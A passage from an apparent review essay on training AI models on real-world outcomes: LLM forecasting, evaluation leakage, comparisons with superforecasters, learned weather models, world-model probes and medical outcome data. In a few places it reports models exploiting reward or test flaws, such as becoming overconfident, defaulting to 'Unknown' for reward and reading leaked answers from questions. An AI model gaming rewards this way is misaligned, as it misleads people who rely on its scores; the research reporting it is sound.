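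Training on outcomes helped most with forecasts of distant events. Ye and colleagues compared their model, trained on several dates per event, with one trained on a single date per event. Using several dates improved the Brier score by 0.072 for forecasts made more than two weeks ahead, but by only 0.017 for those made within three days of the outcome. Their best model was still less accurate than the crowd. On a geometric average, the probability it gave the true outcome was about two thirds of the crowd's, up from about half before training.

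### Rewards that teach the wrong lesson

Small choices in how to calculate the reward can make a forecasting model much worse. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 14 billion weights on 10,000 Polymarket questions, each with news headlines from before the forecast date. One common training method takes each answer's advantage, which is how far its score is above or below its group's average, and divides it by how much the group's scores vary. In forecasting, this division pushes the model towards certainty.

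Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening, and the model makes two forecasts, 0% and 10%. If the event doesn't happen, the 0% forecast has the better Brier score by 0.01. If it does happen, the 10% forecast is better by 0.19. Weighted by how often each case occurs, these margins are 0.009 for the 0% forecast and 0.019 for the 10% forecast, so the correct forecast scores better on average. After the division, the size of the margin no longer matters. The 0% forecast scores better nine times in ten, so the model learns to forecast 0%.

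39% of the forecasts ended up below 10% or above 90%, many at exactly 0% or 100%. Asked whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at an event with Emmanuel Macron, the model answered 0%. Dropping the division cut the share of extreme forecasts to 8%, but some answers then became a nonsensical mix of English and Chinese, so Turtel and colleagues added penalties for nonsense. Ye and colleagues later found that the division makes a model's probabilities worse but leaves its top answer about as accurate as before, so a test that only counted right answers would miss the problem.

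*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different problem, because its questions have no list of possible answers. One question was who would be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025. The model names a person and gives a probability q that the name is right. When the reward depended only on the name, the model had no incentive to report q honestly, and its probabilities scored worse than if it had set q to zero every time.

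They also tried a version of the Brier score, which gives 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one, where q is the model's stated confidence. If an answer has a chance p of being right, the model does best by setting q = p, for an average reward of p². On a hard question where the best guess has a 5% chance, the average reward is 0.0025, practically the same as the zero it gets for answering "Unknown" with no confidence. The model trained this way answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time. Adding one point for a right answer raises the average reward for the same guess to 0.0525, and with this change "Unknown" fell to about 4% of answers. The extra point doesn't depend on q, so the model still does best by setting q = p.

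### Questions made from the news

People write too few forecasting questions to train large models, so Chandak and colleagues generated theirs from 248,000 news articles. One language model wrote up to three questions about each article, and another checked them. This left 52,183 questions out of about 745,000 candidates.

Over 40% of the questions that the checker selected contained their own answers, and Chandak and colleagues tested the effect of training on them. A model trained on 30,000 unfiltered questions became worse at forecasting, probably because it learned to look for the answer in the question. When they removed the leaked answers, training improved forecasting. A carefully filtered set of 10,000 questions gave better results than 30,000 with only the leaks removed.

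This study also has some of the best evidence on the scale claim. The accuracy and probabilities of the open model Llama 3.1 8B both kept improving as it trained on more questions. But in a separate test, a model trained on 20,000 open-ended questions got no better at yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, and one trained on 20,000 yes-or-no questions improved very little on open-ended ones. The final model, trained on both kinds, was also better calibrated on general tests of facts and scientific reasoning, so calibration may be a more general skill than forecasting.

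Every evening in *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), three small models forecast 500 events due the next day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas would be 84–85°F. The following evening, the system looked up the outcomes and trained the models on them. It discarded about 36% of the events because their outcomes were not yet available. Over eight days, all three models generally became more accurate and better calibrated.

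This set-up is cleaner than training on the past because nobody can leak an outcome that hasn't happened. However, the models could search the web freely, including sites that show market prices and betting odds, so they may partly have learned to find and copy human forecasts. Next-day outcomes also exclude slow effects, such as those of the blood pressure drug.

### A near-tie, and both worse than a coin toss

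In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained an open model with 35 billion weights on 2,113 resolved Polymarket questions, using the Brier score as the reward. They gave the model tools to search the web, read pages and look up financial data. They report that it beat four commercial models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, on 265 later questions. It scored 0.254 and Opus scored 0.256.

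That difference is too small to mean much. Over 265 questions it adds up to 0.53, and a single question on which one model gave 15% and the other gave 85% would shift the total by 0.70. Both models also did worse than a constant forecast of 50%, which scores 0.25. Polymarket's traders scored about 0.189.

The test was hard because Afifi and colleagues kept only questions priced between 10 and 90 cents at the cutoff, which removed the easy ones. They also hid the market price from the models, and their filters blocked pages that might reveal later events, so the models had less to read than the traders did.

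The traders were least sure about the 104 questions priced between 30 and 70 cents, so a model with information they lacked should have done better than them there. Instead, the traders scored 0.232 (lower is better), against 0.274 for Afifi and colleagues' model and 0.281 for Opus. A constant forecast of 50% would also have beaten both models. Afifi and colleagues stress that their model's lead over Opus was wider on these questions. On the other 161, the two models were practically equal.

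One of the questions was whether Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by the end of June 2026, with forecasts due on 11 June. The trained model started from Trump's 2018 withdrawal from the nuclear deal with Iran, searched for his positions in the 2024 campaign, and lowered its estimate to 8%. Only its last search found an April article reporting that negotiations were under way, and it raised its estimate to 75%. It then took into account that Trump himself had to attend, and its final forecast was 20%. Opus's forecast was 35%. The market, whose traders had evidently followed the news, was at 11%. No such meeting took place.

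When the models could see the market price, their scores ranged from 0.186 to 0.215, and none reliably beat the crowd. Seeing the price improved the commercial models' scores by 0.055 to 0.075, several times more than any training effect Afifi and colleagues measured. Training did reduce the model's calibration error from 0.185 to 0.128, and it raised the share of questions the model answered from 79% to nearly all.

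### Better forecasts without outcomes

A model can improve about as much without learning from outcomes. In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-weight model without showing it what happened. Instead, another language model graded its work using a rubric that covered whether it had searched for the right things, checked its sources, considered other scenarios and changed its probabilities only for good reason.

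On 126 Polymarket questions, the original model scored 0.221. A tool that let it summarize its findings and continue with a cleared context lowered this to 0.193. Fine-tuning on examples lowered it to 0.162, and the rubric lowered it to 0.147. The tool and the imitation of examples accounted for about four fifths of the improvement, and the rest came from the rubric, which Silver and Sutton would call human prejudgement.

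Chai and colleagues argue that outcomes are too slow and noisy to train on. They examined 150 attempts at 30 live questions and found that attempts with faulty reasoning predicted the right outcome about as often as sound ones. They conclude that outcomes can't reveal bad reasoning. But the same result could mean that the faults they looked for don't matter much, in which case a reward based on outcomes needn't penalize them. Their main results include no version trained on outcomes, so those results don't show which reward is better.

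Three of these studies report a crowd's Brier score on the same yes-or-no questions, and the crowd came first each time. The questions differ, so only scores in the same row are comparable:

| Study | Trained model | Best general model | Polymarket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues, 2025 | 0.190 | 0.202 (OpenAI's o1) | 0.151 |
| Afifi and colleagues | 0.254 | 0.256 (Claude Opus 4.5) | 0.189 |
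| Chai and colleagues | 0.147 | 0.153 (DeepSeek-V4-Pro) | 0.134 |

### Losing to the crowd but profiting from it

A forecaster can be less accurate than the crowd on average and still have information that the crowd lacks. Suppose the true chance of an event is 70%, the market price implies 60% and a model predicts 95%. The model's forecast is further from the true chance than the market's, but a trader who follows it will pay 60 cents for a contract with an expected value of 70 cents.

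In their 2025 study, Turtel and colleagues simulated such bets. For each of 1,265 test questions, they bought one share of whichever side the model considered underpriced and added a cent for costs. Their trained model made $52 and o1 made $39. The market's Brier score of 0.151 implies that a one-share bet typically gains or loses about 39 cents, so luck would move the total by about $14 if the questions were independent. The $52 profit is therefore hard to explain by luck, but luck could easily explain the trained model's $13 lead over o1.

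These simulated bets come closer than any of the average scores to testing whether a model is right when it disagrees with people, and the result is mildly encouraging. o1 made most of the same profit without any special training on forecasts, so the useful disagreements probably came more from general ability than from learning about resolved events. The bets were also on past questions, where even a few leaked answers would produce a profit.

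### How the future leaks into the past

Testing on past events is fast but easy to get wrong. Chandak and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Daniel Paleka and others, *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, which warns against relying on search engines to exclude later news. Publishers update old articles without changing their dates, and a search engine may rank an old page highly because of something that happened since. Chandak and colleagues therefore used fixed monthly snapshots of the news and included only articles from at least a month before each outcome.

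The choice of questions can leak answers too. Suppose a researcher in June collects resolved questions about whether something will happen by December. The only ones already resolved are those where it happened early, so nearly all the answers are "yes". In their 2025 study, Turtel and colleagues avoided this by testing only on questions scheduled to close before they built the data set. Afifi and colleagues set each cutoff between 7 and 90 days before the question resolved. If some of those questions resolved long before their deadlines, a distant deadline would be a clue that the event was about to happen. A model could learn to use this clue in training, which would give it an advantage over the commercial models.

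Training data can also postdate the test questions. According to Thinking Machines' guest post, Mantic's training questions came from August 2024 to December 2025, but its test questions came from the second quarter of 2025. Some of the training prompts may therefore have described events that the model had to predict in the test.

A small leak is enough to change a ranking. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of such claims, discusses AIA Forecaster, a system that scored 0.108 on past ForecastBench questions, against 0.111 for the median of a group of expert forecasters. Its developers found leaks in 1.65% of search results. Knowing the answers to fewer than 3% of the questions would produce that 0.003 lead, and a system that reads several results per question could easily find leaks for that many.

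### AI against superforecasters and markets

Tests on future events avoid most of these problems, and AI systems have recently done very well on them. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* announced that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable on the institute's test from superforecasters, who are people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. ForecastBench combines questions generated from data, such as stock prices, with questions from prediction markets. On the market questions, a system from the company Cassi AI became the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median.

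The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and compares them with newer systems by statistical extrapolation. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving systems with a human score that stays fixed. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in superforecasters, but the institute also concedes that the comparison grows less reliable with time, and it planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

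A more serious doubt about parity is that entrants receive the market price with each market question. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) checked the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by 11 August. At least 442 had scored worse than the price they were given, and after allowing for the number of tests, none had beaten it. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest to beating it. A program that repeated the price would have outscored most of the forecasters without having a world model.

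*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a self-published preprint, estimates that leading models add almost nothing to the information in the price, and that this has not improved as models have grown. It estimates that superforecasters added at least ten times as much as the models, but that figure comes from a single round of forecasts, so the difference may be exaggerated.

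Metaculus runs a live comparison of human and AI forecasters that doesn't depend on forecasts from 2024. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, a difference well within chance. The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four professionals still finished above every bot. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in the separate Metaculus Cup, a bot was in first place on 20 August and AI systems held five of the top ten places. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people.

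These standings are weak evidence about the value of training on resolved forecasts. Cassi's system combines several models with a process for finding and filtering news, and Mantic's entry beat the Metaculus community's forecast in autumn 2025 using models that nobody had trained specifically to forecast. Most of the progress probably came from better general models and better research tools. Mantic's later experiment, published by Thinking Machines, does suggest that training on outcomes adds something different. The best combination of five forecasts included two from the trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. The trained model was about as accurate as the others but made different errors. The experiment didn't test whether it also differs from people in useful ways.

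### When the crowd is wrong

Forecasters have repeatedly been badly wrong about AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with the progress made over the following 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

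According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), AI forecasters underestimated AI progress, just as human forecasters did. In the summer of 2026, the best human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem that year, and OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September. This one case is weak evidence of a mistake, because one in twenty events given a 5% chance should happen. Errors in the same direction year after year are stronger evidence, although Alexander notes that some experts don't think forecasters have a special problem with AI.

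Outcome training should correct this sort of shared human error. If forecasters give 10% to events that happen 30% of the time, about 20 independent outcomes would favor 30% over 10% by 20 to 1, by the same calculation as for the blood pressure drug. The outcomes would not be fully independent, since one breakthrough can settle many questions at once, but a few hundred should be plenty. Researchers could train a model on questions about AI that resolved in 2025 and test whether it beat the crowd on questions that resolved in 2026. None of these training studies did this. They report averages over politics, sport, finance and the other topics the markets cover, where the crowd is usually about right and a model has little to correct.

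Prediction markets also cover only questions that somebody thought to ask. Nobody would open a market on whether a trusted blood pressure drug shortens lives. Chandak and colleagues' method partly avoids this problem because it generates questions from later news stories, including ones about surprising events. It would still miss a harm that no journalist had reported.

Forecasts about the effects of actions are even harder. Alexander reports that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions, such as how the chance of a stock market crash would change if the Democrats won an election. The systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. Experts told Alexander that they expected gradual improvement, but that AI was probably still behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions.

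Even a perfect answer to a conditional question might not help someone decide what to do. If the economy tends to be bad when the opposition wins, the bad economy may have helped the opposition win rather than resulted from its victory. Researchers can't tell which from market outcomes, because each election happens only once. The institute is testing AI forecasters on Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and observe what follows.

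## Models trained on measurements: weather, medicine and planetary orbits

Weather forecasters can't rerun the atmosphere from the same starting conditions, but they get new outcomes every few hours, and their forecasts don't change the weather. Meteorologists have also spent decades turning the physics of air, heat and water into computer simulations, so a learned model has a strong human theory to beat.

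### How a learned weather model works

The leading simulation is the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS) of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). It starts from an estimate of the atmosphere's current state and solves the equations of motion forward in time. A learned model starts from the same kind of estimate but uses a neural network instead of the equations.

ECMWF has a learned model of its own, the AIFS, which went into regular service in February 2025. According to *MAUSAM* (2025), the AIFS first trained on global weather from 1979 to 2018. At six-hour intervals, that comes to about 58,000 snapshots. Each one gives the temperature, wind and humidity at points all over the globe, on 13 levels of the atmosphere. The network takes in the present state and predicts the state six hours later. To forecast ten days ahead, it runs 40 times, each time starting from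 its own last prediction. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) gives the training loss as the mean squared error, which in its simplest form is

L = (1/n) Σ<sub>i</sub> (x̂<sub>i</sub> − x<sub>i</sub>)²

where x̂<sub>i</sub> is the predicted value of one quantity at one point and x<sub>i</sub> is the recorded value. Google DeepMind's GraphCast works in a similar way. Once trained, these models are very cheap to run. *Beyond Resolution* (2025) puts the AIFS's energy use at about a thousandth of a conventional system's.

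A single forecast gives no idea of how likely it is, so forecasters also run ensembles of perhaps 50 forecasts that differ slightly in their starting conditions or in random choices along the way. If it rains in 15 of the 50, the chance of rain is about 30%. GenCast, another Google DeepMind model, makes its ensembles by diffusion, a method that turns random noise into a plausible state of the atmosphere. A newer model, FGN, trains on the continuous ranked probability score:

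CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

Here F(z) is the forecast probability that the temperature will be z or lower, y is the actual temperature, and 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if y is at most z and 0 otherwise. The formula adds up the Brier score for the question "will it be z degrees or less?" over every possible z. Like the Brier score, it is a proper scoring rule.

### Measurements with physics mixed in

The "recorded" values in the training data are not raw measurements. Weather stations, balloons and satellites leave gaps, which meteorologists fill by data assimilation. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) describes this as merging scattered observations with a background forecast. For a single temperature, the calculation is

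x<sub>a</sub> = x<sub>b</sub> + K(y − x<sub>b</sub>), with K = σ<sub>b</sub>² / (σ<sub>b</sub>² + σ<sub>o</sub>²)

where x<sub>b</sub> is the physics model's forecast, y is the thermometer reading, and σ<sub>b</sub> and σ<sub>o</sub> are their typical errors. If the forecast is 20°, the thermometer reads 23° and the two are equally reliable, the data set records 21.5°. Where no instrument measures anything relevant, it records the forecast.

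Most learned models train on ERA5, a data set made by applying a far larger version of this calculation to the whole atmosphere. The physics model behind ERA5 was an earlier version of the IFS, as *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) notes. Learned models usually also depend on the IFS when they run. For example, the AIFS ensemble starts each forecast from the IFS's estimate of current conditions, according to *Multivariate phase-space interpretation of ensemble forecasts* (2026).

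So these models learn partly from outcomes and partly from a human theory about them, but they can still become more accurate than the theory. Suppose the IFS always forecasts nights in a certain valley two degrees too warm. If the valley has a thermometer, its readings correct each new estimate, and the network trains on temperatures closer to the real ones than the IFS forecast. If there is no thermometer, the network learns the IFS's error.

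*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) reports what may be an inherited mistake of this kind. ERA5 understates the strongest winds in tropical cyclones. GenCast and FGN also understate them, even after further training on newer ECMWF data in which these winds are stronger. Another possible explanation is that such winds are rare in the training data.

*Using data assimilation tools to dissect GraphDOP* (2025) describes a global forecasting model that ECMWF has begun to test. GraphDOP trains only on observations, with no output from a physics model, so it is a purer case of learning from outcomes than any of the models that currently lead the rankings.

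### Learned models against the IFS

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, compared temperature forecasts over land for the whole of 2022. They also included a version of the IFS with a standard statistical correction, which learns from past forecasts how far the IFS tends to miss and adjusts for it. In the table, a record is a temperature above anything in ERA5 for that place, month and time of day between 1979 and 2017. The first two columns show the improvement over the uncorrected IFS ensemble three days ahead:

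| Ensemble | All temperatures (CRPS) | Whether a heat record falls (Brier score) | Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFS | – | – | 39–45% |
| IFS with statistical correction | 14% | 14% | 9–16% |
| GenCast | 17% | 21% | 11–21% |
| FGN | 25% | 24% | 9–17% |

Correcting the physics-based forecasts for systematic errors learned from outcomes therefore closed over half of the gap with FGN, for both record and ordinary temperatures. The corrected ensemble also completely missed about as few records as the learned models did.

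Other learned models do worse. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) found that the physics-based IFS ensemble was substantially better than the learned AIFS ensemble at every forecast horizon it examined. Statistical correction narrowed the gap, and most of the remaining difference was at short range.

### Storms that the training data lacked

A model can be accurate on average and still fail in the worst storms. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* by removing strong storms from the training data of FourCastNet, an earlier learned model. They dropped every snapshot in which the air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. Stronger storms have lower pressure, so this removed roughly every hurricane and typhoon of Category 3 or above. For a control version, they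 removed the same number of snapshots at random but kept the strong storms. Both versions then forecast all 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

One of them was Hurricane Lee, whose winds rose by 85 miles per hour in a day. Almost all the control's forecasts reached Category 5 pressure, though about a day late. The version trained without strong storms forecast that Lee would first weaken, then slowly recover to about Category 3. When it started from a storm stronger than anything in its training data, it again forecast weakening. The two versions were about equally good at forecasting everyday weather, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the problem.

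Leaving strong storms out of the training data mattered much less when similar ones from another region remained. Sun and colleagues trained another version without the strong typhoons of the western Pacific but with the strong hurricanes of the Atlantic. It forecast strengthening for all 13 Pacific storms in the test and did about as well as the full model on 3 of them. Smart Cities Dive (2026) reports that Hassanzadeh called this encouraging and unexpected, and that the researchers reached the same conclusion from the unprecedented rain over Dubai in 2024. Winter storms outside the tropics didn't help, although their pressure falls just as low. They draw their energy from a different process, and their winds have a different pattern.

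FourCastNet also got the physics of strong storms wrong when it had trained on everything. In a real cyclone above the surface layer, the inward push of air pressure balances the outward forces on the rotating air:

g ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV

Here g is gravity, Z is the height of a surface of equal pressure, r is the distance from the center, V is the wind speed around the center and f depends on the earth's rotation. ERA5 satisfies this equation because the physics model behind it does. FourCastNet's forecasts did not satisfy it within about 200 kilometers of the center, but the full version still forecast the strength of Category 5 storms fairly well.

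### Which fails first beyond the record

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) ran a much broader test in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. They collected 162,751 heat records from 2020 and tens of thousands of cold and wind records, each more extreme than any value for that location in the training data. Across all weather, GraphCast and a second learned model, Fuxi, forecast temperature better than HRES, the IFS's single high-resolution forecast. For the record-breaking events, HRES beat every learned model at almost every forecast range, meaning how far ahead the forecast was made. The learned models' errors grew almost in proportion to how far the record was broken, as if their forecasts had a soft cap. These models also tended to fail on the same events, much as the Go programs shared a weakness.

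Wessel and colleagues object that this compares two different kinds of forecast. Suppose the record at a place is 40°, and there is a 30% chance of reaching 41° and a 70% chance of reaching 33°. A model that minimizes squared error forecasts the average, 35.4°, so it will never forecast a record in such conditions, however well it has learned the odds. HRES simulates one possible course of the weather, so it can forecast 41°.

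This explains why the learned models forecast too few records, but not fully why their errors were larger. On a day that reaches 41°, the average misses by 5.6°. A single run drawn at random from the same two possibilities is exactly right 30% of the time and misses by 8° otherwise, for a root mean square error of 6.7°, so it should do worse than the average even on record days. HRES did better than the learned models, so it must have either used extra information about those days or had a warm bias. Wessel and colleagues found that on record days HRES was warmer than the average of the IFS ensemble in more than 80% of cases.

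Comparing ensembles with ensembles avoids the problem, and the learned models did better in that comparison. Heat records were broken 48% more often in 2022 than the IFS ensemble's probabilities implied. For FGN, the forecast and actual numbers of records were within about 3% of each other, while the statistical correction implied far more records than occurred. For London at midday on 19 July 2022, every IFS forecast made three and a half days ahead was too cool. These results are good evidence for the correction claim, because the learned models improved on the best human account in the cases where it tended to fail.

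The study covers only heat over one year, though, and a local record is often an ordinary temperature somewhere else, as a 40°C day in London would be in Seville. A model trained on data from both cities can apply what it learned from one to the other, as FourCastNet did with Atlantic hurricanes. If the models' training data ran past 2017, some of the 2022 records may not have exceeded the local temperatures already in that data.

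The evidence on tropical cyclones is more mixed. Chalumeau and colleagues scored how much probability each ensemble gave to a storm's actual position. On this measure, FGN beat the IFS ensemble on about 90% of 41 storms in 2025, and GenCast beat it on 78%. But both learned models understated peak winds, while the IFS stayed within 10% of the reference. The training data contain many examples of the large-scale winds that mostly determine a storm's path, but few of the conditions near the center that its peak strength depends on.

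Which model fails first depends on how far an event lies outside the record. The physics ensemble now fails first for heat that is new to one place but has precedents elsewhere. The learned model probably fails first if nothing similar has happened anywhere, although Sun and colleagues have shown this only for FourCastNet. Physics has the advantage in that case because the equations of motion are the same in weak and strong storms.

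Climate change makes unprecedented weather more common, and there may not be time to collect enough examples to train on. In a press release about Zhang and colleagues' study, KIT (2026), the German university where Zhang works, lists several remedies, including adding simulated extreme events to the training data. If physics models produced those events, the added examples would come from human theory, because the weather they describe hasn't happened yet.

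### A board and a street map

Nobody knows the atmosphere's rules well enough to check what a weather model has learned about them, so researchers have trained models on small systems whose rules they know exactly.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on 20 million games of Othello, a board game in which players place black and white discs and flip the ones they trap. The games consisted of random legal moves, written as lists of squares. The model was never shown the board or the rules, yet its top choice for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. It had not memorized the games, because a version trained without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves still made illegal moves only 0.02% of the time when tested on games with all four.

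Li and colleagues then trained a second network to read the board from the model's internal activity. At the best layer, it misclassified 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% for an untrained model. To check that the model used this internal board, they altered the activity so that one disc appeared to change color. The model's predictions changed to moves that would be legal on the altered board.

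A similar experiment with taxis seemed to have the opposite result. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) took the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan and generated routes between them as lists of turns. They trained one model on the shortest routes and another on random routes. The first model found the shortest route for 97% of new pairs of start and end points.

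Vafa and colleagues then simulated detours by replacing some of the models' turns with other legal turns. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, the share of valid routes from the shortest-route model fell from 99% to 69%. With a 10% chance, it fell to 8%. The random-wandering model produced valid routes much more often, but the street map that Vafa and colleagues reconstructed from its routes included streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. As a control, they drew another map from correct routes, with random errors added at the same rate as the model's own errors. That map was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the model had no coherent map.

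Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the inside of the random-wandering model and found that it did contain a good map. They could read the taxi's position from the model's internal activity with at least 90% accuracy at 99.6% of intersections. When they edited that activity to move the taxi next to its destination, the model usually took the correct turn for the new position. But the model sometimes failed to keep track of its position. After a long drive that was still far from the destination, the signal for the current intersection grew weak, and the model sometimes chose a turn that was legal at a different intersection. Such situations made up 0.1% of its training and 5.4% of one test. Artificially strengthening the signal raised the model's success on the hardest detour test from 63% to 72%.

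The shortest-route model did lack a map. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read its position at only 13% of intersections. Its training routes probably had too little variety, because a driver who always takes the best route never learns where the other streets lead. The quantity of data may have contributed, since there were about 30 times as many random routes. But a third model, trained on ten times as many near-shortest routes, also failed the detours.

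Othello shows the same pattern. Vafa and colleagues found that a model trained on championship games failed as soon as they forced unusual moves on it, while one trained on random games kept playing almost perfectly. The random games again far outnumbered the expert ones, but in both settings, records of skilled behavior gave a model a worse picture of the environment than records of aimless behavior did. A model trained on what experts do, or on the outcomes that follow, can be expected to have gaps in situations that experts don't get into.

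### Orbits without gravity

A predictor can also succeed by learning a rule that works only for the data it has seen. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a model with 109 million weights on ten million sequences of planetary positions from simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 would be perfect).

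Newton's law gives the force between a sun and a planet as

F = G m<sub>1</sub>m<sub>2</sub> / r²

where m<sub>1</sub> and m<sub>2</sub> are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues reasoned that a model that had learned this law should need only a few examples to start predicting forces. They fine-tuned it on a small sample of true forces, and its predictions were poor. They then fine-tuned it on 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best fitted its answers. For one sample of systems the program found F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m<sub>1</sub>)), which doesn't even involve distance. Four other samples gave four other formulas, all nonsense. A comparison model that received the masses, positions and velocities directly led to Newton's law every time.

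They also returned to Othello and fine-tuned a model to draw the board. When the model drew the wrong board, it often allowed exactly the same next moves as the right one. A model can predict legal moves without telling such boards apart, so an internal board good enough for that task may not transfer to other questions about the game.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the orbit model's failure to its input. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own symbol, so the model started training with no information about which bins were close together. It couldn't work out forces because it lacked reliable distances.

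Liu and colleagues gave their own models plain numerical coordinates, and found that the law the models learned depended on how many past positions they were given. A model given only the last two positions represented the gravitational force almost perfectly. One given the last hundred instead represented the dimensions of the planet's ellipse, which is how Johannes Kepler described orbits before Newton. The Keplerian model predicted orbits more accurately, because fitting a curve to many points smooths out noise. Someone choosing between the two by that accuracy would therefore pick the model without the force law, even though an ellipse can't be used to predict what happens when a passing star pulls the planet off course.

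In this case the data were sufficient to identify Newton's law, but the model learned an easier rule. Sometimes the data can't identify the law. *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* (Yuan and Liu, 2026) compares gravity, which weakens as 1/r², with a spring-like force that grows in proportion to r. If both forces equal 1 at a distance of 1, an object circling at that distance moves identically under either, so even a perfect recording of the circle, however long, would not distinguish them.

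A different experiment, releasing the object from rest at a distance of 2, would distinguish the two laws, because gravity would accelerate it inward at 1/4 and the spring at 2. After 0.4 units of time, the two predicted distances would differ by about 0.14. If the instrument's typical error is 0.1, three or four such releases would on average favor the right law by 20 to 1, by the same calculation as for the blood pressure drug.

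An AI system that designs its own experiments could in principle look for such differences. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) tests language models on this in simulated universes with altered laws. In one run, an agent measured how probes moved in a two-dimensional universe and correctly worked out that gravity weakened as 1/r because field lines in two dimensions spread around a circle and not over a sphere. But it missed a constant force pushing objects north, and a judge gave its explanation 4 points out of 10. Textbook physics predicts the 1/r law in two dimensions but gives no reason to expect the northward force. A single run can't establish a tendency, but a system that interprets its measurements through human theory could easily miss effects that the theory doesn't include, and more experiments of the kind the theory suggests would not help.

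### Treatments and their results

Patient records are much harder to learn from than weather records, because doctors affect the outcomes they predict and the records have far more gaps. *Position: Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes*, a paper at ICML 2026, a leading machine learning conference, nevertheless argues that medical AI should use them much more. According to the paper, AI has improved rapidly at diagnosis and prognosis, but models learn about treatment from human opinions and from texts such as journal articles and clinical guidelines. The paper argues that this is already causing faults in leading models and in the main tests of medical AI, and recommends that both training and testing draw on the results of real treatments.

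When a test's answer key repeats a mistake in a medical guideline, developers who choose the highest-scoring model will discard one that has found the better treatment.

The imaginary blood pressure drug resembles two real drugs, encainide and flecainide. In the 1980s, many doctors gave them to people who had irregular heartbeats after a heart attack. Irregular beats were a warning sign of sudden death, and the drugs suppressed them, so most experts expected the drugs to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial randomly assigned patients to one of the drugs or a placebo, and more patients died on the drugs than on the placebo.

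A model trained on the textbooks of the time would have recommended the drugs, and so would one rewarded for making patients' heartbeats steadier. Ordinary death records might not have revealed the harm either, because many heart patients died anyway and doctors had chosen who got the drugs.

That last problem, confounding, has misled researchers even when they had plenty of outcome data. Women who took hormones after menopause had less heart disease than women who didn't, and many doctors concluded that the hormones protected the heart. The Women's Health Initiative, a large randomized trial, found no such protection. A likely reason is that the women who took hormones tended to be healthier and better off to begin with.

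Some invented numbers show how large the effect can be. Suppose a drug raises the risk of death by a fifth for everyone, from 5% to 6% in robust patients and from 30% to 36% in frail ones. A hospital has 1,000 of each, and its doctors give the drug to 900 of the robust patients and 200 of the frail ones:

| | Patients | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the drug | 900 robust, 200 frail | 54 + 72 = 126 | 11.5% |
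| Not on the drug | 100 robust, 800 frail | 5 + 240 = 245 | 27.2% |

If the doctors had chosen at random who got the drug, the death rates would have been 21% with it and 17.5% without it, even though the drug seems to cut deaths by more than half.

If the records show who was frail, a model can compare similarly frail patients and find the harm. But real records often leave out whatever made the doctor hesitate. A language model that reads the doctor's notes as well as the test results might recover some of this, since "struggled to walk from the waiting room" is a fair sign of frailty, though it can't recover what the doctor saw and didn't write down.

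The position paper recommends both patient databases and randomized experiments as sources of outcomes. Patient databases are large, but their data are confounded. Randomized trials avoid confounding by design, but they are expensive, and each answers only a few questions about the patients who enrolled. Models can already learn a treatment's average effects from published results, so the underlying trial data would mainly help them learn which patients the treatment helps and which it harms.

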